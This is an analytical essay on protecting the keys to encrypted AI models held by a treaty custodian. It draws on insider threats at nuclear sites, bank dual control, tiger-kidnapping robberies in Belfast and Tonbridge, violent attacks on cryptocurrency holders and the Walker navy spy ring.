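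Conspiracies among insiders deserve more attention than they get. In a survey of nuclear security experts, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. Yet such groups committed about 10% of the crimes in one database of thefts and attacks, most of which occurred outside the nuclear industry. Schouten reports that in a 1990 study of 62 cases, money motivated 92% of the insiders who conspired with other insiders, compared with 68% of those who acted alone. This fits the bribery experiments, in which officials who could talk and share the profits became more corrupt. Guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

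Bunn and Sagan also give a reason to worry about tamper-evident seals, which the root key ceremonies rely on. Researchers tested 120 types in common use and defeated all of them in ways that normal inspection did not reveal. They used materials from hardware shops and took about five minutes on average.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international guidance on nuclear security, classifies insiders as passive if they only supply information and active if they take part, with or without violence. Its 2008 guide lists coercion, money, ideology and grievances as possible motives. Bunn and Sagan objected that the guide defined an insider as someone with malicious intent, which excludes people who do something dangerous for reasons they think are good. A 2020 revision also covers unwitting insiders, whom an adversary uses without their knowledge.

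The IAEA advises keeping likely offenders out, limiting what each insider can reach, and assuming that somebody will try anyway. The last step is easy to neglect. Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds* (2017) reports Sagan's view that an insider attack is unlikely on any given day but likely over time. A 1% annual risk, for instance, adds up to 26% over thirty years, and a custodian might have to store models for that long.

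### Whether more guards make a site safer

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards could make the sites less secure. Every new guard is another possible insider, and one insider may be able to defeat all the other guards. Guards may also become less careful when they expect colleagues to catch whatever they miss, which Sagan calls social shirking. Managers who feel safer may take more risks.

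Sagan compares the insider problem to aircraft engines, in a passage that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces. An extra engine helps if another one stops, but it could also catch fire and bring down the aircraft. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures are catastrophic. If each engine has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of losing the aircraft is 1% with one engine, 0.8% with two and 1.2% with three, so adding the third engine makes the aircraft less safe.

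Shirking is harder to quantify. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends on this assumption and tried milder ones. The table shows the chance that at least one guard does the job.

| Guards | Each newcomer takes off 15 points (Sagan) | Each newcomer cuts effectiveness by 15% (Bunn) | Each newcomer cuts effectiveness by 5% (Bunn) |
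|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn's versions are more plausible, since six guards are usually of some use, but nobody has measured the real rate. Bunn suggested estimating it from mock attacks designed by people independent of the guards. The Y-12 case, which became public the same year, shows why that independence matters.

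Bunn also argued that a larger force can handle an insider better. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the defenders are in serious trouble, but a force of twenty would be barely affected. A larger force also has enough people to apply a two-person rule to critical tasks, or a three-person rule like the one Russia's nuclear weapons guards use.

Other specialists thought Sagan had overstated the problem. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) argued that an earlier article in the same journal, evidently Sagan's, had exaggerated the pitfalls of redundancy, and *Redundancy and nuclear security* (Apostolakis, 2004) considered the idea of little relevance to guarding nuclear sites. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a site that keeps hiring guards. Security rose at first, then fell because the capacity to supervise guards had not grown with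 their number. Shirking made the decline worse, but overconfidence alone did not. The simulation tests Sagan's logic more than it provides independent evidence, because its equations assume that insiders become more likely as supervision is stretched.

The disagreement depends largely on what a single insider can do. Under a 5-of-7 rule, one corrupt key holder is like one disloyal guard among twenty, because the others can still protect the key. But a corrupt system administrator who can change the software on the hardware module could defeat the other protections, like the burning engine. A custodian can therefore have several key holders but should keep the number of people who can tamper with shared equipment very small. If each such person has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 5% with five people and 18% with twenty.

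Key holders can shirk too. If each of the seven assumes the other six have read a request carefully, they may approve one that nobody has read. Asking each holder to write down reasons before seeing anyone else's vote would make shirking harder.

Extra rules can also weaken security. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) points out that the most dedicated workers will get around security measures that stop them from doing their jobs. Bunn saw an example at a Russian institute that stored weapons-grade material behind two radiation detectors. On Thursdays, fumes from the building next door set off the more sensitive detector, so the staff switched it off, and every insider knew which day a theft would be easier.

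### Pressure on both people at once

The two-person rule protects against one person acting without authorisation, such as an officer who has become unstable or been bribed. It works well for this because the second person probably doesn't have the same problem at the same time.

A government can pressure both people in a two-person rule at once. The two officers in a Minuteman crew serve in the same air force and answer to the same commander. The United States has no reason to see this as a flaw, since it wants both of them to obey its lawful orders. The same arrangement would be a weakness for an international custodian, because a ministry could compromise two key holders from its country with a single order.

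The two-person rule was also not designed to counter threats to families. Bunn and Sagan cite a bank robbery in Northern Ireland in which criminals reportedly overcame a two-manager rule by holding the managers' families hostage, and a study of major crimes that found such coercion often succeeded. They point out that no background check can stop people from acting to protect their families. The reliability programme might make it easier for a frightened officer to step aside, but only if the officer can do so before having to meet the attacker's demands.

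The submarine safe offers better protection because the crew cannot open it, however frightened they are. A custodian could copy this by having a separate group in another country release a one-time code for each approved use, so that the key holders could not unlock a model on their own. The custodian would need to make the arrangement public, because an attacker who didn't know about it might still threaten the key holders' families.

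## Bank vaults and payment keys

Banks have more experience with criminals who threaten an employee's family than nuclear forces do. Banks have also lost keys and passwords to staff who stole or sold them. Most of their rules are aimed at dishonest employees and work less well when an honest employee acts out of fear.

### How banks divide control

Dual control requires two people to act together, for instance by each entering one of a vault's two combinations. The FDIC's *Other Assets and Liabilities* (2018), a checklist for American bank examiners, includes whether opening and closing the vault requires dual control. Examiners also check that somebody counts the cash without warning and that tellers can't process transactions on their own accounts. The restriction on tellers is an example of separation of duties, which prevents one person from both carrying out a transaction and checking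 it.

Banks also limit how much a single person or place can lose. A teller needs an officer's approval for withdrawals above a set amount. A branch can protect itself by sending surplus cash to a central depot, but this makes the depot a better target. One depot that robbers entered in 2006 held more than £200 million. A custodian could limit its losses by giving each model a separate key and having no master key.

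The card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, applies similar rules to cryptographic keys. When staff handle a readable key by hand, they need dual control and split knowledge, which means nobody knows the whole key. According to WithPCI's *3.7.6 Split knowledge and dual control for manual key management operations*, which reproduces the rule, cutting a key in two doesn't meet the requirement. Someone with half of a 128-bit key has only 64 bits left to guess, and a well-funded attacker can try every possibility.

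The usual solution is to make each part as long as the key. Suppose the key is 1011. The bank picks a random first part, say 0110, and writes a 1 in the second part wherever the key and the first part differ, which gives 1101. Either part alone is compatible with all 16 possible keys. Unlike Shamir's method, this one needs every part, so losing one part loses the key.

The standard also restricts these parts to as few people as necessary, as WithPCI's *3.6.1.3 Access to cleartext cryptographic key components* describes. A custodian would need to be less strict, because a 5-of-7 key is designed to have two more holders than any one use requires. WithPCI's *3.7.8 Formal acknowledgment of key-custodian responsibilities* also requires holders to confirm that they understand and accept their duties. This makes it harder for a corrupt holder to plead ignorance, but it doesn't help a holder who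 is being threatened.

Compulsory leave is meant to expose fraud that is already under way, because most embezzlers have to be at work constantly to hide it. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996, revised October 2025) calls for employees in sensitive posts to be away for at least two consecutive weeks. During an employee's absence, a colleague does their daily work, the bank cuts off their remote access, and nobody may carry out their instructions.

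At a custodian, leave might expose a technician who had to keep altering the logs. It is much less likely to expose a key holder who copied a key once, because the copy creates no gap in the accounts. Leave also makes it easier to block use of the key. If seven holders each took two weeks a year at different times, a 5-of-7 key would have only six available holders for 14 weeks of the year, and a saboteur would then need to stop two people instead of three.

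### Stolen keys and sold passwords

Splitting a key does not protect it if someone prints the whole key. According to internal reports described in ITWeb's *Postbank to replace 12m bank cards after security breach* (2020), this happened at Postbank, a South African bank that pays social grants. Someone printed the master key in readable form at an old data centre in Pretoria, and employees stole it. The 36-digit key let them decrypt the bank's operations, change its systems and generate codes for customers' cards.

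FinTech Futures' *Postbank replaces 12m cards after employees steal master key* reports that the employees used the key for more than 25,000 fraudulent transactions between March and December 2019. Customers lost about $3.2 million. Replacing some 12 million cards was expected to cost the bank around $58 million, 18 times as much. The employees apparently stole for themselves, so there is no bribe to compare with the loss. A custodian of AI model keys also risks insider theft whenever it creates a key, backs it up or moves it to new equipment. Its hardware security modules should do all of this without displaying the key.

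In July 2025, Brazilian police arrested an IT worker at C&M Software, a company that connects smaller banks to the country's instant payment system, PIX. He told police that he had sold his login to hackers who had approached him, according to The Record's *Brazilian police arrest IT worker over $100 million cyber theft*. He allegedly received 5,000 reais for the access and another 10,000 for helping to build a tool that diverted the money, according to Security Affairs' *IT Worker arrested for selling access in $100M PIX cyber heist*. The total was about $2,700. CyberInsider puts the theft at roughly 800 million reais ($140 million) from six institutions, which would be more than 50,000 times the alleged bribe.

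That is far below the prices in the bribery model, where a holder with $5 million to lose and a 10% chance of being caught would want at least $560,000. But this worker was junior and had much less to lose. By the same formula, someone with $100,000 to lose would take $2,700 if they thought the chance of being caught was below about 3%. The key's value to the buyer affects the seller's price only if the seller knows it and bargains. A custodian could therefore pay its key holders very well and still be vulnerable to the bribery of a technician whose login reaches the same equipment.

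### The Northern Bank robbery

In a tiger kidnapping, criminals hold an employee's family or friends while the employee goes to work and opens the vault for them. The name comes from the way the criminals stalk their victims beforehand, according to RANE's *Ireland the Latest Tiger Kidnapping Trend* (2006).

The vault at the Northern Bank's Belfast headquarters held large amounts of cash and took two key holders to open. On the evening of Sunday 19 December 2004, armed men went to the homes of the two people who would have the keys the next day, Kevin McMullan and Chris Ward. The Irish Times' *Northern Bank accused changed rota, trial hears* gives the prosecution's account of what followed. The men at McMullan's house were dressed as police officers and said a relative had been in an accident. They put a gun to his head, drove his wife away and told him they would kill her if he disobeyed.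 Others held Ward's family at home and took him to McMullan's house, where the gang explained the plan to both men.

On Monday Ward and McMullan went to work separately, carrying phones the gang had given them. Early in the evening Ward took a holdall of cash to a bus stop, handed it over and was back at the bank nine minutes after leaving. This was probably a test. A van then collected the rest in two loads. The gang left Ward's house at 10.15 pm, about 24 hours after arriving, and released McMullan's wife in a forest. It had stolen £26.5 million. The Independent Monitoring Commission (2005), which the British and Irish governments had set up to report on paramilitary groups, concluded that the Provisional IRA was responsible, which the IRA denied.

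John O'Connor, a former head of the London police's robbery squad, said in the Sun Journal that the gang probably took two officials because the vault had two sets of combinations. The gang therefore had to know who would be on duty. McMullan said he hadn't known that Ward was the other key holder until the gang brought him to the house, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seized banker denies knowing keyholder rota*. But the rota hung inside a door in the cash centre, as Ward's lawyer pointed out in The Irish Times' *Northern Bank had security failures, trial told*. The 35 or 40 people who worked there could read it, as could cleaners, guards and a delivery company's staff. Hiding key holders' identities from one another may help prevent collusion, but it doesn't stop a kidnapper who can read the schedule.

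A custodian could choose its key holders at random on the day. If its module picked five of the seven, an attacker who had already seized five would have a 1 in 21 chance of holding the right group. But the custodian would then need a way to draw again when a holder was ill, and each new draw would give the attacker another chance.

Training didn't help McMullan. He had attended a lecture on kidnapping the week before, but the gang knew about it and told him to forget what he had learned. Ward's lawyer said that an entrance alarm had never been activated and a panic button wasn't connected. Better equipment would probably have made little difference. Both men spent hours at the bank without a gunman beside them and still didn't raise the alarm, because their families were hostages.

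People have done worse than open a vault when their families were held hostage. In 1990, according to the Sun Journal, the IRA took families hostage to force civilian employees of the police to drive car bombs to three military sites. The bombs killed six soldiers and a chef. A key holder may likewise hand over a key to save their child, even if they believe the stolen model could kill people.

Police came to suspect that Ward was the gang's inside man, partly because he had drawn up the rota on the Friday before the robbery. The Irish Times' *Trial for £26.5m robbery collapses* reports that his trial collapsed in 2008 after it emerged that others could also have known who had the keys, and the judge found him not guilty. By then the bank had dismissed him. His solicitor said that police had held him longer than anyone else in Northern Ireland's history. A key holder who expects this treatment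 has a reason to hide a threat even after it has passed. A custodian could promise that holders who report coercion will keep their pay and legal support until a court decides otherwise.

### The Securitas depot robbery

Securitas, a security company, stored banknotes for the Bank of England at a depot in Tonbridge, Kent. The depot's manager, Colin Dixon, had instructions not to tell colleagues where he lived, to vary his route and to stay in his car if police stopped him. On 21 February 2006 two men in police uniform pulled him over on his way home. He got out and sat in their car, and they handcuffed him. They then told his wife that he had crashed, and took her and their young child to the farm where the gang was holding him.

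At 1.21 am Dixon rang the depot's bell with a gang member in police uniform beside him. The entrance was an airlock, which had to be opened by a control-room operator who had been in the job for four months. In KentOnline's *Securitas depot worker* (2007), the operator recalls assuming that something had happened elsewhere on the site. He let both men in. The fake policeman overpowered him, and Dixon opened the gate for the gang's vehicles without being asked. Dixon urged the staff to obey, and none of the 14 people the gang tied up pressed an alarm. Seven masked men stole almost £53 million, according to Kent Police's *Solving Securitas* (2026). They left at 2.44 am, abandoning another £154 million that wouldn't fit in their lorry.

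Dixon could not have got the gang in if the operator had kept the door shut. Nobody had threatened the operator or his family, so he could act independently, as dual control requires, but he was new and the man at the door was his boss. He needed a rule that nobody, including the manager, could enter at an unexpected hour until somebody at another site had confirmed the visit. A custodian's junior staff would need the same right to refuse its director-general.

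The gang also had help from inside. Emir Hysenaj had come to the depot through a recruitment agency about two months earlier, and he filmed the interior with a hidden camera. He asked an unsuspecting colleague about security on three occasions, including why both loading-bay doors couldn't be open at the same time, according to KentOnline's *Inside man quizzed colleagues*. Vetting only the people with keys would have missed Hysenaj, because he didn't need a key for his part.

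### What banks changed

In October 2006, RANE reported that the Irish bank officials' union wanted a security review. RANE also advised businesses to require two people to open a safe, a rule the Northern Bank gang had defeated in Belfast two years before. The rule still makes the crime harder. O'Connor estimated that the robbery took more than a dozen people, with at least four guarding each family. At that rate, holding the families of five key holders would take at least 20 guards, probably in several countries.

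Other changes limit what a kidnapped manager can order people to do. Professional Security's *Tiger kidnap warning* notes that guards often have no codes or keys to the cash areas, and describes arrangements where they report to a central manager at their own company instead of to the site's management. The Tonbridge operator might have questioned Dixon's arrival more readily if he had reported to someone other than Dixon.

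Irish banks had a procedure for alerting the police before any money left the building. In February 2009 a gang took three hostages, including the girlfriend of a junior employee at the Bank of Ireland in Dublin, and sent him to work with a photograph of them. After seeing it, his colleagues helped him collect €7.6 million, and nobody told the police until he had handed over the money. The colleagues themselves faced no threat, so a second key holder whom the attackers haven't threatened may still give in out of sympathy.

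There is little evidence that these changes reduced tiger kidnapping. In 2009 an Irish politician still put the rate in Ireland at almost one a week. The rate might have been higher without the precautions, but tiger kidnappings are hard to count. IFSEC Global's *Eye of the tiger* explains that the term covers a collection of offences and has no legal definition. Many victims are also afraid to report the crime.

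### Making it impossible to hurry

A time lock delays the opening of a vault, no matter who tries to open it. Some locks keep the vault shut until a set hour, and others start a countdown when somebody enters a valid code. The delay makes employees less useful to kidnappers, who have to hold them for longer and are more likely to be discovered. Cryptocurrency owners are much easier targets because they can often transfer everything they have within minutes.

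Soon after the Tonbridge robbery, a commenter on security expert Schneier's blog post *Kent Robbery* (2006) argued that a time lock would not have stopped it, because the gang was in no hurry and could have come when the vault was due to open. The commenter added that requiring more people to open the vault would only mean more hostages. The point about time locks is a good objection to the short delays that suit a bank. The Tonbridge gang held Dixon for about eight hours, and the Belfast gang held two families for a full day and carried out the theft around normal business hours.

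A delay of several days leaves more time for somebody to discover the kidnappings. Suppose, for illustration, that each family's kidnapping has a 1% chance of being discovered in each hour, and that one discovery ends the whole operation. The table shows how likely the kidnappers are to remain undiscovered.

| Time they must hold the hostages | One family | Two families | Five families |
|---|---|---|---|
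| 8 hours | 92% | 85% | 67% |
| 1 day | 79% | 62% | 30% |
| 3 days | 48% | 24% | 3% |
| 7 days | 18% | 3% | 0.02% |

Delay and dispersal strengthen each other. Kidnappers might manage to hold five families for a night, or one family for three days, but almost certainly not five families for three days. The risk to the kidnappers probably also rises with time. The Belfast gang had to let Ward's family contact people who would miss them on the Monday, and by Thursday it would have had to deal with employers, schools and neighbours.

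The delay helps only if somebody uses it. When a request starts the countdown, the custodian should tell all seven holders and the inspectors, and send someone to see each holder and their close family in person. A few people outside the group should be able to cancel the request. They could also abuse this power to block legitimate requests, so cancelling should require at least two of them and a written reason. The hardware module has to enforce the delay, because holders who can rebuild the key from their shares on a laptop can skip it.

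Kidnappers may hurt a hostage to find out whether a time lock's delay is real. If the custodian has publicised the delay and nobody can shorten it, violence gains them nothing, and the holder can truthfully say they have done everything asked. But some attackers won't know or believe this. A time lock is therefore better at discouraging kidnappings than at protecting people a gang has already seized. It also has little effect on a government that can detain a holder's brother for a year, or on anyone who threatens to take revenge later if a request fails.

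### The cost in an emergency

The delay does harm when the custodian needs a model urgently, perhaps to understand a cyberattack by a similar model. Suppose that a three-day delay would prevent a theft with a 1% chance of happening each year, and that a real emergency comes once in ten years. The delay is then worthwhile if the theft would do more than 30 times as much harm as one day of waiting in an emergency, or 60 times if the delay would prevent only half of such thefts. Ordinary safety research can easily wait three days, but the response to an attack that spreads in hours cannot. A custodian that expects to face such an attack might do better to keep a weaker, less dangerous model ready for immediate use.

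Kidnappers would target anyone who could authorise an emergency override. Requiring all seven key holders to agree would make the override very hard to abuse but also unreliable, because people tend to be hard to reach in emergencies.

The custodian can save time by starting the countdown as soon as an emergency looks likely and cancelling if it passes. False starts do little harm at first, but if they become routine, inspectors will start to ignore them and a coerced request could pass as one more precaution. Any holder who suspects an attack should be able to stop a pending request immediately, and the custodian should decide afterwards whether to restart it.

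## Kidnapping and family threats against cryptocurrency holders

People who keep the keys to their own cryptocurrency can be coerced just as a bank manager can, but they have no second key holder or time lock to protect them. Anyone who has the key can send the money abroad within minutes, and no bank can reverse the payment. As Olejnik explains in *Physical attacks on crypto holders*, an attacker can force the owner to make a transfer without having to break the system. This is called a wrench attack, after a web comic about getting a secret out of someone with a $5 wrench instead of a cyberattack.

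Among people attacked for a key, cryptocurrency holders are the group with the best records. Several companies, a software developer and the French government all count these "wrench attacks", while tiger kidnappings are often included in general robbery statistics. But those keeping count don't know how many people own cryptocurrency and keep the key at home, so their figures can't be used to calculate the risk per holder.

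### What victims and news reports reveal

*Investigating Wrench Attacks* (Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues, 2024) is, its authors believe, the first study of these crimes. They found 105 incidents that met their definition in 146 news articles published between December 2014 and October 2023, before the recent wave in France. They also interviewed ten victims and experts, who described 11 attacks. They found no reports of attacks in about 110 million posts on underground forums, and three accounts by victims on Bitcointalk, the largest cryptocurrency forum.

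The news reports included 38 burglaries, 24 kidnappings, 23 robberies and six murders. About a quarter of the attacks happened when people met to trade cryptocurrency in person. Attackers got what they wanted in 70 of the 99 cases with a known outcome. Victims included experienced owners who took security seriously.

Most attackers in the news reports were strangers working in groups, and only 11 of the 105 victims had a known earlier relationship with the attacker. In the interviews, friends, relatives or business partners of the victim were involved in five of the 11 attacks. Journalists probably hear less about attacks by people the victim knows. A custodian that prepares its key holders only for attacks by strangers could overlook the threat from a former husband or business partner.

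Victims had reported only two of the 11 attacks to the police. Some feared that a report would expose them as cryptocurrency owners, and others feared the attackers or doubted that the police would help. All the victims had signed up for the interviews as experts and disclosed the attacks only during the conversation. Eleven attacks are too few to estimate how many go unreported, but they suggest that a custodian can't assume its holders will report an attack.

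### Why the counts differ

DL News (2026) reports that the analysis company TRM Labs counted about 55 attacks worldwide in 2025, while the developer Jameson Lopp counted more than 70. CoinDesk's *Crypto crime is getting violent* reports that the security company CertiK confirmed 72. The figures for the first half of 2026 differ even more.

| Who counted | Worldwide | France | What the count includes |
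|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, to late June | 46 | 30 | Publicly known attacks, successful or not |
| CertiK | 52 | 33 | Public incidents that it could verify |
| French authorities | – | 77 | Incidents known to the authorities, including attempts |

The French government counted more attacks in France than either company found worldwide. CertiK (2026) attributes the gap to its narrower method, which excludes attacks that never became public.

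The counting method also affects the trend. CertiK's count for France more than tripled, from 10 in the first half of 2025 to 33 a year later, while the official count rose by only 71%, from 45 to 77. Part of CertiK's increase may therefore come from better press coverage. CertiK's worldwide count then fell by half, from 35 in the first quarter of 2026 to 17 in the second. Official French figures suggest a much smaller drop, from the 41 incidents that the judicial police recorded in the first quarter to 36 in the second. The second-quarter figure is the half-year total of 77 minus those 41, which assumes that both official figures use the same definition.

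Victims paid in 12 of the 46 cases counted by Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, according to The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026). That is 26%, down from 49% in 2025 and 67% in 2024. Chainalysis thinks indiscriminate attacks in France have displaced the better-planned ones of earlier years. The drop is not evidence that owners have learned to protect themselves. With so few cases, four more payments would have raised the rate to 35%.

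The crime remains profitable despite a lower success rate. Victims lost more than $30 million in the half-year, or about $650,000 per attempt, including failed attempts. One theft may have skewed this average. CertiK describes a British victim who surrendered about $24 million, which would be most of the total if Chainalysis included it. But a gang hoping for such a victim may accept many failures.

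The organisers also leave most of the risk to others. CertiK describes attacks carried out by young men recruited through messaging apps for a fixed fee. Loupia (2026) reports in *La gendarmerie démantèle un réseau d'enlèvements liés aux cryptomonnaies* that French police arrested four people in September 2026 on suspicion of ordering kidnappings, three of whom had allegedly run the network from prison. Long sentences are unlikely to deter organisers who are already in prison and can hire others to carry out the attacks.

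### Relatives as targets

Attackers increasingly target the owner's relatives or acquaintances instead of the owner. Chainalysis found that the share of such attacks rose from almost nothing in 2021 to between 25% and 30% by early 2026. In France the share was over 40%.

In May 2025, kidnappers seized the father of a cryptocurrency entrepreneur on a Paris street, cut off one of his fingers and sent his son a video, Fortune (2025) reports. Police freed the father after two days. Garcia (2026) reports in *France is experiencing wave of crypto assault* that other attackers allegedly doused an influencer's father in petrol. Four men are to stand trial near Paris for holding a mother captive. The kidnappers demanded 10 million and threatened to behead her. A court in Morocco has already convicted the alleged organiser, according to *10 millions réclamés, une mère menacée d'être décapitée* (Laamoudi,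 2026).

The Chainalysis figures understate how often families are involved, because many attackers seize the owner and the family together. Loupia (2026) reports in *Une famille ligotée chez elle pour un code crypto* that on 8 January 2026, five men held a couple and their three children at home near Le Mans for 40 minutes to get an access code. Police detained seven suspects in November.

CertiK suggests that relatives have more predictable routines and less training than the cryptocurrency owner, and that most owners will abandon any security procedure when someone they love is in danger. Attackers can also use drivers and assistants as leverage. If each of a custodian's seven key holders has five close relatives, the custodian has to protect 35 more people who never agreed to take on the risk.

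### Finding the owners

Criminals can now use leaked databases to find the homes of cryptocurrency holders. In 2014 a Bitcointalk user had called the idea of armed burglary "absurd" because an attacker would have no way of knowing which house to break into. In 2024 a French tax official allegedly stole and sold files on wealthy cryptocurrency owners, including their addresses, phone numbers and holdings. In January 2026 the tax-reporting company Waltio disclosed a breach affecting about 50,000 users. Asianet Newsable reports that the stolen data included email addresses and portfolio information. CertiK describes how criminals combine such records with social media and property data to work out where a person lives, how much they own and who their relatives are.

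Chainalysis considers the tax files the most likely cause of the French wave. It also treats the fact that 93% of French victims were local residents as evidence of planning, but this is weak evidence because most cryptocurrency owners in France at any given time presumably live there. Detailed files should also have made the attacks more accurate, yet Chainalysis calls them indiscriminate. The files could still have caused indiscriminate attacks if cheap copies reached less capable gangs. CertiK's data don't show how often attackers used information from insiders, so the leaks are a plausible but unproven cause of the increase.

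Even if a custodian kept perfect secrecy in its own offices, its key holders' names could leak from tax authorities, banks, insurers and travel agents, which would all have records showing who worked for it. The custodian can't control those records, but it can give many employees the same job title and pay so that a tax return doesn't reveal which of them holds a key.

### The Balland kidnapping

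In the early hours of 21 January 2025, kidnappers took David Balland and his wife from their home in central France and held them at separate addresses. Balland was one of eight co-founders of Ledger, a French company that makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, but he had not worked there since 2021.

The gang then contacted another co-founder, Éric Larchevêque, and demanded about €10 million in cryptocurrency, according to ForkLog, which cites the newspaper Le Parisien. The kidnappers cut off one of Balland's fingers and sent Larchevêque a video of it. Investigators let Larchevêque pay part of the ransom, which kept the negotiations going and helped them find the gang.

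Strauss reports in *Kidnapped co-founder of French crypto firm Ledger had his hand mutilated* that more than 90 officers from the GIGN, an elite French police unit, took part in the rescue. They freed Balland on Wednesday night. On Thursday, police found his wife tied up but uninjured in a car. The authorities traced, froze and seized nearly all the cryptocurrency the kidnappers had received. About a year later, police in Spain arrested a man they described as the last member of the gang still at large, according to DL News' *Police arrest suspect in Ledger founder kidnapping case* (2026).

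Lopp argues in *Unchained Physical Attacks Are on the Rise* that the kidnappers didn't expect to get the money from Balland and took him hostage to pressure a more prominent colleague. If so, a custodian's key holders could be targeted in the same way after they retire, or because a current holder cares about them. Cancelling a former holder's credentials protects the key but not the person, so any personal protection should continue for some years after the job ends.

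### Does the usual advice work?

Cryptocurrency holders are usually advised to say nothing about their holdings, require several people to approve a transfer, delay large payments and keep a decoy wallet. Much of this advice comes from people who sell protection. CertiK offers security assessments to executives, and Lopp co-founded Casa, which sells storage that requires several keys. The advice may still be right, but the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal.

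Eight of the ten people whom Ordekian and colleagues interviewed recommended keeping a low profile. In at least 27 of the 105 news cases, the victim was a professional or public figure in the cryptocurrency world. Measuring how much publicity raises the risk would require knowing what share of all owners are public figures. Discretion might have prevented one of the interview cases, in which a man in a bar saw the balance on the victim's phone, stabbed the victim and took the phone. But a low profile can't undo the leak of a tax file, and attackers also pursue people who merely seem likely to be rich.

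Requiring several signatures stops a lone victim from transferring the money, but none of the cases that Ordekian and colleagues describe shows an attacker giving up for that reason. They recommend the arrangement partly because it gives victims "plausible deniability", a believable claim that they can't pay. But if owners who control all their money can make the same claim, attackers have reason to doubt honest victims too, and may use violence to find out who is lying. An owner's signing arrangement is private, but a custodian could publish its threshold and let inspectors confirm it, which would give attackers less reason to think a key holder is lying.

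Even attackers who believe the claim may take a hostage and wait for the other signers to approve the request. CertiK recommends placing signers in different regions, but a gang can still send the others a video of the hostage, as Balland's kidnappers sent one to Larchevêque. The signers therefore need to agree beforehand not to approve anything while a colleague or a colleague's relative is missing. Some may break that agreement, which is another reason to let any holder stop a request.

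The evidence on delays is better but mixed. Ordekian and colleagues found two cases in which attackers forced a transfer through an exchange, a company that trades and stores cryptocurrency. Both exchanges held large or suspicious payments for 24 hours, and the victims reported the transfers in time to stop them.

A longer delay had a very different effect in Yonne, southeast of Paris. The Tribunal de Paris (2026) reports that attackers tied a man to a chair, beat him, threatened to mutilate him and demanded $400,000 in cryptocurrency. When they learned that the transfer would take seven days and nobody could speed it up, they drove away with his partner and child. He got free and told a friend, who called the police, and the court later announced the hostages' release. The delay kept the attackers from getting the money at once and gave the police time to act, but it also led the attackers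 to kidnap two people during what had been a home robbery.

The effect of a delay seems to depend heavily on when attackers learn of it. A gang that knows about it beforehand may choose another victim, and one that learns of it only after leaving has lost its chance to respond. The worst time is during the attack, when the gang still holds the family. Three cases can't establish a general rule, and researchers can't count the gangs that stayed away. But the cases support publicising a custodian's time lock widely, in the languages of the places where its holders live, rather than assuming that attackers will have read the treaty.

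Decoys have the least evidence behind them. Ordekian and colleagues list empty wallets and false access details among the reasons attacks failed, but they don't say how many attacks failed for each reason or what happened to the victims afterwards. The researchers also suggest software that could produce a false proof that a wallet is empty. Such a proof might satisfy a street robber, but a gang with the owner's tax records would know roughly how much the owner was hiding.

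### How a treaty key differs

A thief can use stolen cryptocurrency as soon as it arrives, but a key to an AI model is worth nothing to most gangs unless they also have the encrypted file, suitable hardware and a buyer. Ordinary criminals will therefore probably attack a custodian's key holders less often than they attack cryptocurrency owners. Some might still kidnap a key holder to demand money from the custodian, and others might work for a buyer who already has the file.

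Police can sometimes recover a ransom. They recovered nearly all of Balland's, and Malaysian authorities froze about 2.5 million of the 3 million dollar-linked tokens that a South Korean family paid in April 2026. Nobody can freeze a copied key. But one share of a 5-of-7 key is useless on its own, so a custodian could tell each holder to surrender a share or card immediately if threatened and to report it as soon as possible. The custodian would then issue new shares and destroy the old ones. Cryptocurrency owners with a single key lack this option. Surrendering a share would do very little harm as long as fewer than five holders were affected, and holders would not have to choose between protecting their families and protecting the key.

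Official protection is also more practical for seven people than for every cryptocurrency owner in France. In July 2026 the French government announced a plan based on intelligence, a network of experts and better police coordination (Bayard, 2026, *Crypto-kidnappings*). The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase spent $6.2 million on private security for its chief executive in 2025, according to a report quoted by DSHR's Blog (2026). At that price, protecting seven holders would cost about $43 million a year. Less famous people with no published address should cost much less to protect, especially if their shares never leave a guarded building.

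The success of the French police depends on their being on the victim's side. In five of the news cases that Ordekian and colleagues studied, the attackers were corrupt police officers, some of whom took victims to police stations and used false accusations to make them pay. A government that wanted a model could use the same methods with far more authority, and no rescue unit would come for the people it detained. Officers assigned to guard a holder's family would also know where each member lived. A custodian should therefore avoid relying on one country's police to protect as many holders as are needed to use the key.

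## Espionage records and vetting by intelligence agencies

A key holder can also betray a custodian without being threatened, and police protection does not prevent that. In October 1967 John Walker, a warrant officer in the US Navy, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington with a list of cipher settings and offered to sell more. His job gave him lawful access to the navy's keys. He sold them until he retired in 1976, and the friend and relatives he recruited continued to supply secrets until 1985.

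### The Walker ring

*The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (Naval History Magazine, 2010) describes how Walker started spying. He was a watch officer at submarine headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, and was short of cash because of a bar he had opened. At work he photocopied a secret key list, which gave the following month's settings for a cipher machine. He put the copy in his pocket and drove to Washington the next day. The KGB's station chief compared the list with papers from another spy, decided it was genuine and paid Walker a few thousand dollars.

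The navy worried less about losing cipher machines than about losing their key lists. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American forces lost 30 of the widely used KW-7 machines in Vietnam, and North Korea captured the same model when it seized the spy ship Pueblo in January 1968. The armed services kept using the KW-7 for top-secret messages because they assumed that nobody could read the traffic without the key lists, which Walker was already selling. *Ultra and the Walker Case* (Smith, 1997) cites a KGB defector who said that Walker's material let the Soviets decipher more than a million messages. The security of an encrypted AI model would likewise depend on keeping its key secret.

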